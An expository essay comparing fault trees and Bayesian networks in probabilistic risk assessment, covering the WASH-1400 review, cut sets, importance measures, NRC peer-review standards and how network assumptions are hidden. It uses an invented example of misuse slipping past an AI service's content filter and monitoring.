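# Bayesian networks and fault trees compared: auditability and regulatory acceptance

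## Fault trees, Bayesian networks and what a reviewer has to check

Fault trees and Bayesian networks are models for calculating the probability of an accident or other harm from the probabilities of its causes. Engineers in American missile and aerospace programmes developed fault trees in the early 1960s, and nuclear engineers adopted them in the 1970s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published the standard treatment of Bayesian networks in 1988, and reliability engineers began using them in the 1990s. Analysts use both in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they estimate how likely and how severe accidents are from a model of a whole system, such as a reactor or a spacecraft.

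A regulator usually has to decide whether to trust an estimate from a model that someone else built, so it matters how easily an outsider can examine the model. Many safety engineers think a fault tree is easy to examine, while the assumptions in a large Bayesian network are hard to see because they are spread across its probability tables and the pattern of its arrows. Judging that view requires knowing what each model contains and what a reviewer does with it.

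### The fault tree

An analyst builds a fault tree by starting from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and working backwards. She writes its possible causes beneath it, then the causes of those, and stops at causes she does not need to break down further. These are called basic events, and each is given a probability. Gates connect each level to the next. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes several other gates but treats them all as special cases of these two.

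According to the handbook, the inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the output, as "valve closed through human error" is of "valve closed". The inputs to an AND gate together cause the output, but the gate doesn't show what caused the inputs. In the handbook's example, a plant loses all its on-site direct current if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. The gate looks the same whether the generators fail for unrelated reasons or one flood can disable both.

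The discussion from here on uses an invented example. The operator of an AI service screens requests with a content filter and monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour. An attempt to misuse the service succeeds (T) if the filter misses it (C, probability 0.10) and account monitoring also misses it (M, 0.20), or if it comes through an unprotected endpoint (E, 0.005), a point of access that neither safeguard covers. Event B is the combination "C and M".

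In the fault tree, T is at the top, above an OR gate whose inputs are the basic event E and the event B. B is above an AND gate whose inputs are the basic events C and M.

The arithmetic takes two lines. If C and M are independent, so that a miss by the filter leaves the chance of a miss by monitoring unchanged, then the AND gate multiplies:

P(B) = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The OR gate adds its inputs and subtracts their overlap, here treating E as independent of B:

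P(T) = 0.02 + 0.005 − (0.02 × 0.005) = 0.0249

About one attempt in forty succeeds, which anyone can confirm by hand. But the fault tree diagram doesn't show the assumption that the events are independent, which enters only when their probabilities are multiplied. Someone skilled enough to word a request so that it gets past the filter may well also know how to keep an account inconspicuous, and in that case 0.02 is too low.

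In a full PRA, an event sequence diagram starts with an initiating event, such as a fire, and traces how the later successes and failures of safety systems lead to the possible outcomes. Fault trees are attached to the initiating event and the later events to show their causes and calculate their probabilities. *Risk models and accident scenarios in the total aviation system* (Roelen, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2014) applies this method to aviation, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) applies it to spaceflight.

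### The Bayesian network

A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. A variable without parents has one probability for each of its states. Every other variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of the variable's states for every combination of its parents' states. A variable can have more than two states, unlike an event in a fault tree, which either happens or doesn't. A pump, for example, can be sound, degraded or broken.

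Any fault tree can be converted into a Bayesian network. Portinale and Bobbio (2013) describe how in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*. Each basic event becomes a variable without parents, each gate and its output become a single variable with a table, and the connections stay the same. In the misuse example, arrows run from C and M to B, and from B and E to T. The table for B expresses the AND gate in numbers.

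| Filter misses (C) | Monitoring misses (M) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| no | no | 0 |

The table for T has a 0 where neither B nor E occurs and a 1 in its other three rows. The network then yields 0.0249, the same as the tree. The analyst can also enter values between 0 and 1. Portinale and Bobbio describe a control system that fails when both its power supplies fail, then suppose that a third supply, shared with other equipment, is free 30 per cent of the time. If both original supplies fail while the rest of the system is working, the table entry for system failure drops from 1 to 0.7.

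Arrows matter in a network, and so do the places where there are none. Two variables are conditionally independent, given a third, if learning the value of one reveals nothing more about the other once the third is known. In the example C plainly bears on T: if the filter misses an attempt, the probability of success rises from 0.0249 to 0.204. But anyone who already knows whether B and E occurred learns nothing further about T from C, and for that reason no arrow runs from C to T. Assumptions of this kind let the whole model break into small pieces. Kabir and Papadopoulos (2019), in *Applications of Bayesian Networks and Petri Nets in Safety, Reliability, and Risk Assessments*, give the general rule, that the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each one's probability given its parents. Here that means:

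P(C, M, E, B, T) = P(C) × P(M) × P(E) × P(B given C, M) × P(T given B, E)

C and M appear in this product as separate factors because neither is a parent of the other and they share no parent. The network therefore represents the assumption that made P(B) equal to 0.02, but a reader can find it only by noticing the missing connection between C and M.

Networks also run backwards, from effects to causes. Suppose the operator learns that an attempt succeeded. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it came through the unprotected endpoint:

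P(E given T) = P(T given E) × P(E) / P(T) = 1 × 0.005 / 0.0249 ≈ 0.20

A cause that looked negligible beforehand accounts for a fifth of the successes. Given a success, the probability that the filter missed the attempt rises from 0.10 to about 0.82, and the probability that monitoring missed it rises from 0.20 to about 0.84. Portinale and Bobbio updated probabilities in the same way for an industrial controller with three redundant channels. Before any failure, a digital input unit was more likely to be faulty than a digital output unit (0.106 against 0.093). Once the whole controller had failed, the output unit was more likely to be faulty (0.204 against 0.172), because the design has more redundancy on the input side and a faulty input unit does less damage. They concede that some of these updated probabilities can in principle be calculated from a fault tree too, though fault-tree software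 usually leaves them out.

### The reviewer's questions

Whichever model lands on the desk, the reviewer has the same five things to find out:

1. Is the structure right?
2. Is anything missing?
3. Where does each number come from?
4. Does the arithmetic reproduce?
5. Which assumptions drive the result?

The best-documented early attempt to answer these questions was a review of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. In that study, a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT used fault trees and event trees (close relatives of event sequence diagrams) to estimate the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. Critics attacked its calculations so vigorously that the NRC appointed an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis in 1977, according to the NRC's short official history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The committee's findings, published in *Risk Assessment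 Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), show what a reviewer can find by asking each question.

The committee objected to the structure of the earthquake analysis. Rasmussen's team had reasoned that at least two safety systems must fail before the reactor core melts, and had calculated the chance of a double failure by a method that the committee judged incorrect. An earthquake strains the entire plant at once. The committee also noted, as a possible omission, that fire was not among the important causes of accidents in the study, although a serious fire had struck the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama the year the study was published. The committee thought a complete model was impossible even in concept, so it wanted reasonable assurance that whatever the analysts had left out was small.

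They worried most about the source of the numbers for human error. Data on operators' mistakes were thin, and where the data ran out, the study seemed to rely on expert opinion. A fault tree doesn't show where its numbers come from. The 0.10 for the content filter would look the same in the misuse tree whether it came from ten thousand test prompts or from a guess.

Lewis and colleagues found the clearest error by recalculation. In response to a concern about contaminated groundwater, the study had said that strontium-90 in a modest river would stay well below the permitted concentration. Using the study's own release figures, they got a concentration ten times above the limit. The error was in the study's analysis of consequences, outside the fault trees, so a reviewer has to check more than the diagram. Among the assumptions that drive the result, they singled out certain rates of human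 error, on which the overall risk depended heavily. They also pointed to other researchers whose different assumptions about earthquakes turned a negligible contribution to the risk into a possibly significant one.

### Auditability, accuracy and acceptance

The Lewis committee reached two verdicts that sit oddly together until one separates the qualities at issue. It called the study "inscrutable", and it called the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. (One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.)

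Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can trace, check and recalculate a model's results from its documents and files. Lewis and colleagues used an older word, scrutability, to mean that a serious co-worker should be able to find the technical basis of a result and reproduce the calculation without undue hardship. The Reactor Safety Study failed that test even though it used fault trees, which are supposed to be the easier kind of model to read. It was nearly a foot thick, with eleven appendices and no index, and readers who followed a topic from one part to the next never quite found what they were looking for.

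Auditability does not determine accuracy. The committee wrote that a reader who cannot follow a calculation has no grounds for confidence in it, but has not shown that it is wrong. The committee could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, though it was certain that the study understated the uncertainty. The misuse tree is about as auditable as a model can be, but its answer is wrong if the filter and the monitoring tend to miss the same attempts.

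Regulatory acceptance, a regulator's willingness to rely on a kind of model in rules, licences or oversight, does not follow automatically from either of these. In *BFL*, a paper on a logic for querying fault trees, Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2022) list American aviation and nuclear regulators among the bodies that require fault trees, along with a standard for road vehicles. Roelen and colleagues describe a looser arrangement in aviation, where advisory material on certifying aircraft mentions fault trees by name and PRA remains mostly confined to the aircraft's technical systems. Acceptance also owes something to teaching. By 1981 more than 200 NRC staff and contractors had taken a course in fault trees and related methods, and Vesely and colleagues wrote their handbook partly as its textbook, citing the Lewis committee's call for wider use. Nuclear reviewers find fault trees easy to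 read partly because the NRC paid for this training, and a fair comparison with Bayesian networks has to allow for that.

### The dispute

Engineers who prefer fault trees cite their simple notation. Roelen and colleagues, who adapted an earlier Dutch model to cover the whole aviation system, see the great advantage of fault trees in "a very simple set of rules and symbols" that can still handle very complex systems. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, attribute the popularity of fault trees partly to how easy they are to interpret and to their use in communication between people of different backgrounds. Both remarks are based on professional experience, and a count of the mistakes that reviewers catch in each kind of model would be stronger evidence.

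The objection to Bayesian networks is sharper. In 2001 an article in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* appeared to suggest that they could cut the cost of assessing safety software. Four specialists, including Bloomfield and Courtois, replied in a letter, *Search for the Unnecessary* (2002). Two variables in the article's network had seven parents each. Even with only two states per parent, the probability table for each variable would have 2⁷ = 128 rows, and they thought it ludicrous that an expert could fill one in believably. They added that nobody had solved the problem of validating such a network when data are sparse. They also found variables in the published diagram with no parents or children, an error that any careful reader could see, whereas a wrong number in a large table would be much harder to spot.

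Advocates of networks reply that fault trees hide dependence between events. Portinale and Bobbio call the assumption of independent events the major weak point of fault-tree analysis. Lewis and colleagues imagine an accident that needs three separate failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the accident has a probability of one in a million, but if a single fire can cause all three, that figure means very little. The criticism is fair to the usual calculation but too strong for the method itself. Vesely and colleagues tell analysts to write dependence into the events, as "A occurs given the occurrence of B", and the NASA handbook of Stamatelatos and colleagues explains how to add common causes to a tree. However, the analyst has to think of doing so, and a reviewer looking at a tree without such entries cannot tell whether she dismissed the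 dependence or never considered it.

Advocates also deny that outsiders can verify fault trees as large as those used in practice. Simple symbols are of limited help to someone who has to read a great many of them. A risk assessment for the Space Shuttle can involve hundreds of trees and tens of thousands of accident sequences, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues. The NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* records a speaker at a meeting remarking that models had reached a size "no one ever imagined" when work on fault trees and event trees began.

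The case for networks is that they record reasoning that would otherwise go unwritten. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998), in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, observed that an assessor judging a safety computer weighs evidence as different as the designers' record, compliance with standards and test results, and that the argument linking this evidence to a verdict stays mostly in the assessor's head. They hoped that a network would make the argument "visible, communicable and auditable", but described their own network as a first, unvalidated version. Littlewood, Strigini and Courtois, three of the four people who wrote the report, also signed the 2002 letter. In it they called the formalism helpful, but objected to tables that experts had filled in without sufficient knowledge and to the idea that the formalism could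 replace evidence.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing models with different content. The misuse tree is easier to read than a network in which the filter and the monitoring can fail together, but it leaves out that possibility. The tree is only slightly easier to read than a network that also assumes independence and has only zeros and ones in its tables for B and T.

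## How a reviewer checks a fault tree

A reviewer of the misuse tree starts with its gates. She reads each one as a sentence, such as "an attempt gets past both safeguards only if the filter and monitoring both miss it," and checks whether it is true. This takes a minute with three basic events. In a large tree, the meaning of a gate near the top depends on hundreds of events below it, so reviewers also work from a list of the combinations of failures that the gates imply.

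### Cut sets

A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if taking away any one of its events leaves a combination that is no longer enough. To find the minimal cut sets, an analyst writes each gate as an equation, with a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, and substitutes downwards until only basic events remain:

T = B + E = (C · M) + E

The minimal cut sets are {C, M} and {E}. The combination {C, M, E} would also cause T, but it is not minimal because either {C, M} or {E} alone is enough.

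Logic errors that are easy to miss in a diagram are easier to see in the list of cut sets. Suppose the analyst had mistakenly drawn an OR gate above C and M. The cut sets would be {C}, {M} and {E}, and the reviewer would see that, according to the tree, an attempt succeeds whenever the filter misses it, even though monitoring could still catch it. The calculated probability of T would be 0.2836, more than eleven times too high.

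The algebra also brings together a cause that appears in two places. Suppose both safeguards need the same logging service, and each misses the attempt if that service fails (L). The diagram would show L twice, in separate branches, but the equation reduces to:

B = (C + L) · (M + L) = (C · M) + L

The combinations of L with C and of L with M drop out because L is enough by itself. L is therefore a single point of failure for two safeguards that looked like a double barrier. If L has a probability of 0.01, an analyst who evaluated the two branches separately and multiplied the results would get about 0.023 for B instead of the correct 0.0298.

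### Which numbers to check first

A reviewer rarely has time to trace every probability to its source. Importance measures help her choose. The Fussell-Vesely importance of a basic event is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by the probability of the top event:

FV(C) = 0.02 / 0.0249 ≈ 0.80

FV(E) = 0.005 / 0.0249 ≈ 0.20

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the top event's probability would rise if the basic event were certain to occur. If the filter missed everything, the probability of T would be 0.204, and if every attempt came through an unprotected endpoint it would be 1:

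RAW(C) = 0.204 / 0.0249 ≈ 8

RAW(E) = 1 / 0.0249 ≈ 40

| Basic event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses (C) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8.2 |
| Monitoring misses (M) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.2 |
| Unprotected endpoint (E) | 0.005 | 0.20 | 40.2 |

The two measures rank the events differently. The filter and the monitoring account for most of the present risk, so the reviewer wants good evidence for their probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20. The endpoint contributes little because it is rare, and the estimate for T depends on its staying rare. If the operator has lost track of some endpoints and the true probability of E is 0.05, the probability of T nearly triples, to 0.069.

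Both importance measures are calculated from the same model as the estimate. If the analyst has wrongly treated two events as independent, their importance values are wrong too, and a cause that she left out has no importance value.

After choosing which numbers to check, the reviewer reads the documents behind the tree to see what supports each one. A comparison with experience can look more reassuring than it is. WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, defended its method with a chart of 50 cases in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the predicted one. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the successful predictions were for simple items such as meters and switches, where the prediction follows directly from the known failure rate of a single component. The chart supported the component data but hardly tested the trees. However, they defended the study's use of human-error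 data from outside the nuclear industry against critics, because they considered experience with other complex systems run by well-trained people entirely relevant.

### Missing causes

Calculations on a fault tree cannot reveal events that were left out of it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, reports that General Electric's staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure when they tried to estimate the probability of a disaster at the Hanford weapons reactors in the 1950s. Reviewers therefore bring their own list of events. The Lewis committee's list had eight entries, including fire, earthquakes, floods, acts of violence, massive electrical failure and human error. Each can disable several systems at once. The committee thought the main protection against common causes was to deal with such initiating events directly, because most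 of them are known and can be counted.

A reviewer also has to compare the tree with the plant. Lewis and colleagues found that cables at Browns Ferry, the site of the 1975 fire, had been laid in violation of the separation rules, which are meant to keep a fire in one cable tray from disabling redundant safety systems. A tree drawn from the design documents would have treated those cables as separate. Omissions can also make a plant look worse than it is. The staff at Browns Ferry improvised and saved the reactor, but the main analysis in WASH-1400 gave no credit for that kind of adaptability, which Lewis and colleagues doubted anyone could quantify.

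Reviewers can also overlook important parts of a study. Human error was central to the study's results, and the committee was surprised that so few outside critics had commented on it. No committee member had professional expertise in human error, so the committee relied heavily on advice from others.

### Independence, cut-offs and size

Suppose monitoring misses half of the attempts that the filter misses, instead of a fifth. The probability of B rises from 0.02 to 0.05, and that of T from 0.0249 to about 0.055. The diagram and the list of cut sets do not change. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check, for every cut set with two or more events, whether something could make those events happen together.

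That is practical for a short list, but a large nuclear model has too many cut sets for the software to keep, let alone for a person to read. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, describe the usual remedy, truncation, in which the program discards cut sets whose probability falls below a cut-off and keeps a few thousand. Truncation always lowers the estimate, and the analyst cannot know by how much. In their illustration, a program keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and discards a million at 10⁻¹¹ each. The kept sets add up to 10⁻⁶ and the discarded ones to 10⁻⁵, so the reported risk is roughly a tenth of the total. They wrote that most practitioners largely ignored the problem.

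In the misuse example, a cut-off of 0.01 would remove {E}. The estimate would fall only from 0.0249 to 0.02, but the results would no longer include the event with the highest risk achievement worth, and nobody reading the list would know to ask about it.

Cut-offs are even riskier when combined with assumed independence. A program may well discard a cut set of three unlikely failures because the product of their probabilities is so small. If one fire can cause all three, the discarded cut set may belong near the top of the list. Lewis and colleagues made this objection to WASH-1400, which had analysed only the event trees that normal analysis suggested were likely enough to lead to a core melt. A common cause could set off sequences that this screening had excluded.

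The arithmetic on the retained cut sets is usually approximate too. Most programs add the cut sets' probabilities, a method called the rare-event approximation. For the misuse tree, this gives 0.025 instead of 0.0249. The approximation is less accurate when failures are common. Epstein and Rauzy consider a system that fails if any three of its six components fail, where each component fails with a probability of 0.1. The system has 20 minimal cut sets of three components, each with a probability of 0.001, so the approximation gives 0.02, while the exact answer is 0.01585.

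Another difficulty is that cut sets list only failures, while an accident sequence usually includes systems that worked. The probability that the filter misses an attempt and monitoring catches it is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, but a program that ignored the success would report 0.10. Programs correct for this in various ways, which Epstein and Rauzy call "more or less mathematically justified".

Researchers tested the standard calculation method against an exact one on a large event-tree model from the nuclear industry. They used a binary decision diagram, which represents the same logic in a different form, to calculate all 181 of the model's accident sequences exactly. The standard method gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases and, to a lesser extent, ranked components wrongly by importance. The researchers had developed the exact procedure themselves and tried it on only one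 model, and they warned against drawing definitive conclusions. The result still matters for auditability, because a reviewer who recalculates a large tree with the usual software can get the same wrong answer as the analyst when both programs make the same approximations.

Regulators knew about the issue. In 1989 the NRC set up a committee under the physicist Herbert Kouts to review NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American plants that updated WASH-1400. According to *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* (Taylor, 1990), the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the cut-offs for low-frequency events were appropriate. Size is also a problem in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration's risk model has 4,552 nodes.

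### A review without rules

WASH-1400 was the first full test of whether outsiders could check a large set of fault trees, and they could not do it properly. Lewis and colleagues called the study "inscrutable". They thought peer review was the best way to make such complex work credible, but found that the state of the document had made it very difficult. Every reviewer they knew of had struggled to find information or follow a line of thought through the study. In their example, about thirty pages on common causes appeared word for word in both the main report and an appendix, and another appendix referred readers to both without noting that the text was the same.

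The notation caused none of these problems, and the committee did not object to the method. In a footnote to its test of scrutability, the committee conceded that it is debatable how much difficulty a reader should have to accept. It recommended keeping the supporting documents and making them available to responsible reviewers, even though this takes money and staff time.

Few organisations could have reviewed the study thoroughly, even if the document had been clearer. The study had taken three years and, according to the NRC, had cost $3 million. Many of the people competent to examine it worked for the reactor industry, and Lewis and colleagues suspected that this inhibited them somewhat. Reviewers also had little time between the draft and the final version.

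Reviewers who found errors had no way to make sure anyone corrected them. The study's staff grouped similar comments and answered them together, often defensively. One reviewer told the committee that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version. Several reviewers had asked the staff to label deaths in the summary charts as "early fatalities", since the charts left out later deaths from cancer, but the staff did not respond. The committee thought many of the complaints were not worth attention, but it judged the response to valid criticism weak.

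Experts who had studied the trees closely still disagreed about the result. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, had commissioned its own reviews of the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the two sides agreed on most issues. But the Lewis committee could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. EPRI's consultants thought the study had most likely overstated the mean risk by a factor of 12, and had made its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. As an industry sponsor, EPRI had an interest in finding that the risk was overstated, but little interest in finding that the error bars were too narrow.

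### Standards and peer reviewers

The early reaction to WASH-1400 shows that fault tree notation did little to secure acceptance. According to the NRC's history, the Commission accepted the Lewis committee's findings and told its staff to use the method with caution. The Kouts committee, in the report that Taylor sent to the commissioners, recalled a harsher instruction to avoid the study and its methodology in regulatory work. European regulators and engineers accepted the same kind of trees much more readily, partly because Reginald Farmer and his colleagues in Britain had used similar methods for some time. Risk studies led to design changes at Swedish and German plants. American policy changed only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which was of a type that WASH-1400 had rated among the most probable.

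The guidance and policies that now make fault trees reviewable in the United States date from 1981 onward. That year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* gave analysts and reviewers the same symbols and rules for building a tree. According to Bartel, the Commission issued its policy statement endorsing probabilistic risk assessment in 1995 and Regulatory Guide 1.174, on using risk estimates to support changes to a plant's licence, in 1998.

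The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) then produced a joint standard for the PRA of nuclear plants. It divides the work into elements such as initiating events, systems analysis, human reliability, data and quantification, and sets requirements for each. Analysts must, for example, look for dependence between systems, justify their data and show that lowering the cut-off would not change the result much. The standard specifies what an analysis must achieve and mostly lets analysts choose the method.

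In Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200 (December 2020), the NRC endorses the standard, with its own clarifications and exceptions, and the industry's guidance on peer review. A plant owner who wants to rely on a PRA in a licensing request has to show that the model meets the relevant requirements and that independent reviewers have examined it.

The reviewers are specialists who had no part in building the model. Before they visit the plant, they receive much of what readers of WASH-1400 lacked:

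- the fault trees and event trees, with the model files;
- notebooks describing each system, the assumptions about it and the sources of the data;
- the human-error analyses and the results, including the leading cut sets;
- the owner's own assessment of the model against the standard.

The reviewers then question the analysts, inspect parts of the plant and record how well the model meets each requirement. They sort their criticisms into findings, which the owner has to resolve, and optional suggestions.

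To close a finding, the owner corrects the model or its documentation, and a separate team of independent reviewers can then confirm that the correction is adequate. If the correction introduces a new method or significantly extends the model, that part needs a new peer review. If a finding is still open when the owner applies to the NRC, the application must explain why the finding does not undermine the decision. The company with 34 unresolved deficiencies in 1975 had no such procedure.

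One purpose of Regulatory Guide 1.200 is to let NRC staff concentrate on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns instead of reviewing the whole underlying model in depth. When nuclear regulators describe fault trees as legible, it is partly because other specialists have already reviewed them.

### Different teams, one system

Competent teams analysing the same system should build similar fault trees and get similar answers if the method is as transparent as its supporters believe. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, tested this in the 1980s. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, lists four exercises, on systems reliability, common-cause failures, human reliability and event sequences.

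*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes an exercise in which ten teams worked on the same problems about the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The teams had to identify, model and quantify the dependent failures, and the organisers compared the results. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes an exercise on human reliability with fifteen teams from eleven countries. The teams came from industry, utilities, licensing organisations and research institutes, and one of their two cases concerned routine testing and maintenance.

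The Joint Research Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988) said that in the nuclear exercises, even techniques believed to be well established, "such as the fault tree technique", had yielded some very interesting lessons. A measured spread between the teams' results would be much better evidence than this general remark of how far an answer depends on who builds the tree. But the centre clearly did not take agreement for granted. It complained that published risk studies were hard to compare, and it found the exercises useful enough to plan another on an ammonia storage plant, with 13 teams from ten countries.

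The exercises also helped to create the legibility they were testing. They were meant partly to produce agreed procedures, and the centre credited them with giving the participants a common language. Bartel recounts that General Electric lacked such a language in the 1950s, when its statisticians were unfamiliar with reactors and its engineers with statistics. By 1990 the field had a small group of experienced reviewers. Kouts had served on the Lewis committee before he led the review of NUREG-1150, and the members of that review included Norman Rasmussen, who had directed WASH-1400.

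Part of this comes from the notation. Anyone who has learned the AND and OR gates can check the logic of a small tree, and cut sets turn a large one into statements that a plant engineer can confirm or reject. Neither depends on a standard. But the diagram doesn't include the evidence behind the numbers, the search for missing causes or the reasons for assuming that events are independent. In nuclear power, these depend on required documents and trained people. The record of nuclear reviews can't separate the effect of the notation from the effect of those documents and training, because nearly everyone involved was already a specialist. Experiments on how well people read diagrams could help to do so.

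## Where a Bayesian network keeps its assumptions

The misuse tree assumes that the filter and the monitoring miss attempts independently of each other, though its diagram doesn't show this. A Bayesian network lets an analyst drop that assumption, but she then has to make several others. A reviewer who knows only fault trees may not know where to look for them.

### A common cause in the misuse example

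Suppose some attempts use a technique that the operator has not met before. Such an attempt is more likely to get past the filter and also more likely to get past account monitoring. Call this condition N, "the attempt uses a new technique", with a probability of 0.10. In the network N has no parents, and arrows run from it to C and to M. C and M used to have one probability each. Now each has a table:

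| New technique (N) | Probability that the filter misses (C) | Probability that monitoring misses (M) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| no | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The separate miss rates stay where they were:

P(C) = 0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.10

P(M) = 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.20

But the two safeguards now miss the same attempts more often:

P(B) = (0.10 × 0.55 × 0.65) + (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.15) = 0.03575 + 0.00675 = 0.0425

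B rises from 0.02 to 0.0425, and the probability of T nearly doubles, from 0.0249 to 0.0473. New techniques make up 10 per cent of all attempts but 84 per cent of those that get past both safeguards.

Testing each safeguard separately would give 0.10 and 0.20 under either model, so a reviewer can't use those tests to tell which model is right. The reviewer needs results for both safeguards on the same attempts. In the network, N and its two arrows mark a possible dependence, and the four table entries determine its size. If both of C's entries were 0.10 and both of M's were 0.20, the diagram would look the same and P(B) would be 0.02 again.

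A fault tree could also show the dependence. The analyst replaces the AND gate under B with an OR gate above two AND gates. One AND gate has the inputs "new technique" (0.10), "filter misses a new technique" (0.55) and "monitoring misses a new technique" (0.65). The other has the matching events for familiar techniques (0.90, 0.05 and 0.15). No attempt belongs to both branches, so their probabilities add up to 0.0425. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) uses the same idea for fault trees that share components. Once the analyst has fixed the state of everything the trees share, she can treat the rest as independent. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a program that generates fault trees with common causes, such as an engine burst whose debris damages several parts of an aircraft. The program assumes that all other faults are independent, so the trees still omit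 any common cause that nobody entered.

The drawback is that B would need four branches with two conditions like N, and eight with three. The network's diagram would gain only one variable per condition, but the tables for C and M would grow to four rows and then to eight. The complexity is the same, although the diagram does not show it. It also adds computing time. According to *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams* (2013), the "rigid assumptions of conditional independence" in a fault tree make it quick to calculate.

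A reviewer of the enlarged network has six kinds of assumption to find:

| Assumption | In the misuse network | What the diagram shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrows | Only N makes C and M occur together | A gap |
| Arrow direction | New techniques cause misses | The arrowhead |
| States and their boundaries | What counts as a "new" technique | A label at most |
| Table entries | The four miss rates; the zeros and ones for B and T | Nothing |
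| Prior probabilities | 0.10 for N, 0.005 for E | Nothing |
| Variables left out | The attacker's skill, for example | Nothing |

### Reading the arrows

N (whether the technique is new) is a common cause of C (the filter's result) and M (monitoring's result). If the reviewer doesn't know whether a technique is new, learning that the filter missed an attempt raises the probability that monitoring also misses it from 0.20 to 0.425. Once she knows, the filter's result no longer changes that probability. Monitoring misses 65 per cent of attempts that use a new technique, whether or not the filter caught them. Drawing the network this way therefore assumes that novelty is the only thing connecting the two kinds of miss. The reviewer can dispute this assumption in plain words, for example by pointing out that a skilled attacker might evade both safeguards with a familiar technique, or that an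 outage of a shared logging service might disable both.

A chain encodes a similar assumption. Suppose the operator adds a variable D, "the operator discovers the misuse", with an arrow from T, forming the chain E → T → D. E then affects D only through T. This implies that, among successful attempts, the operator discovers those that came through an unprotected endpoint as often as those that got past both safeguards. That is implausible for an endpoint nobody monitors, so the reviewer would ask for an arrow from E to D.

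The review *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, on causal diagrams in health research, advises people drawing a diagram to worry more about the arrows they leave out than the ones they put in. An arrow allows for an effect of any size, while a missing arrow means that one variable has exactly no direct effect on another. The review recommends assuming an arrow between any two variables and justifying each omission.

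That advice is practical for the misuse network, where nine of the 15 pairs of variables have no arrow, but much less so for a large model. In *Bayesian Networks in DNV*, Næss and Hanea (2013) surveyed the use of networks at DNV, a Norwegian risk consultancy. They describe a model of oil-well blowouts with about 150 variables and 150 arrows, in which about 11,000 of the 11,175 pairs have no arrow. Many of the missing arrows are harmless because one variable acts on another through a third, but a reviewer still needs the analyst to say which omissions matter. Users of the model's first version could not look for missing arrows because they changed probabilities with buttons and scrollbars and did not see the full network.

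Even when people draw an arrow, they often don't state its basis. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 diagrams. For 50 of them, the researchers gave no basis for the arrows. For 11, they mentioned supporting evidence without citing it, and for the other 11 they cited published evidence. In 39 cases, the researchers adjusted for a different set of variables than the diagram indicated, leaving some out or adding others. Medical researchers use these diagrams to choose variables for an analysis, not to calculate the probability of an accident, but the mismatches show that a diagram may not match what the analysts calculated.

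The direction of an arrow is visible in the diagram but hard to test. By convention, an arrow runs from cause to effect. If the analyst reverses the arrow between N and C, they can use Bayes' theorem to calculate a new table, in which the technique is new in 55 per cent of the attempts that the filter misses and 5 per cent of those it catches. Taken alone, the two versions give the same probability for every combination of N and C, so counts of past attempts cannot show which is right. But they give different predictions about the effect of a better filter. With the original arrow, the share of attempts using new techniques stays at 10 per cent. The reversed arrow absurdly implies that a perfect filter would cut that share to 5 per cent.

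### States, priors and variables left out

Two people may disagree about whether an attempt uses a "new technique". One might count a familiar trick translated into another language as new, and the other might not. Where they draw the line affects the 0.10 for N and all four miss rates, but the label in the diagram would be the same either way.

Railway engineers met this problem with a measurable quantity. Bearfield and Marsh, in *Generalising Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks*, built a network of train derailments that includes this table for the probability that a derailed train stays clear of adjacent lines and the edge of the track area:

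| Curvature of the track | Derailment above 15 mph | Derailment below 15 mph |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.90 |
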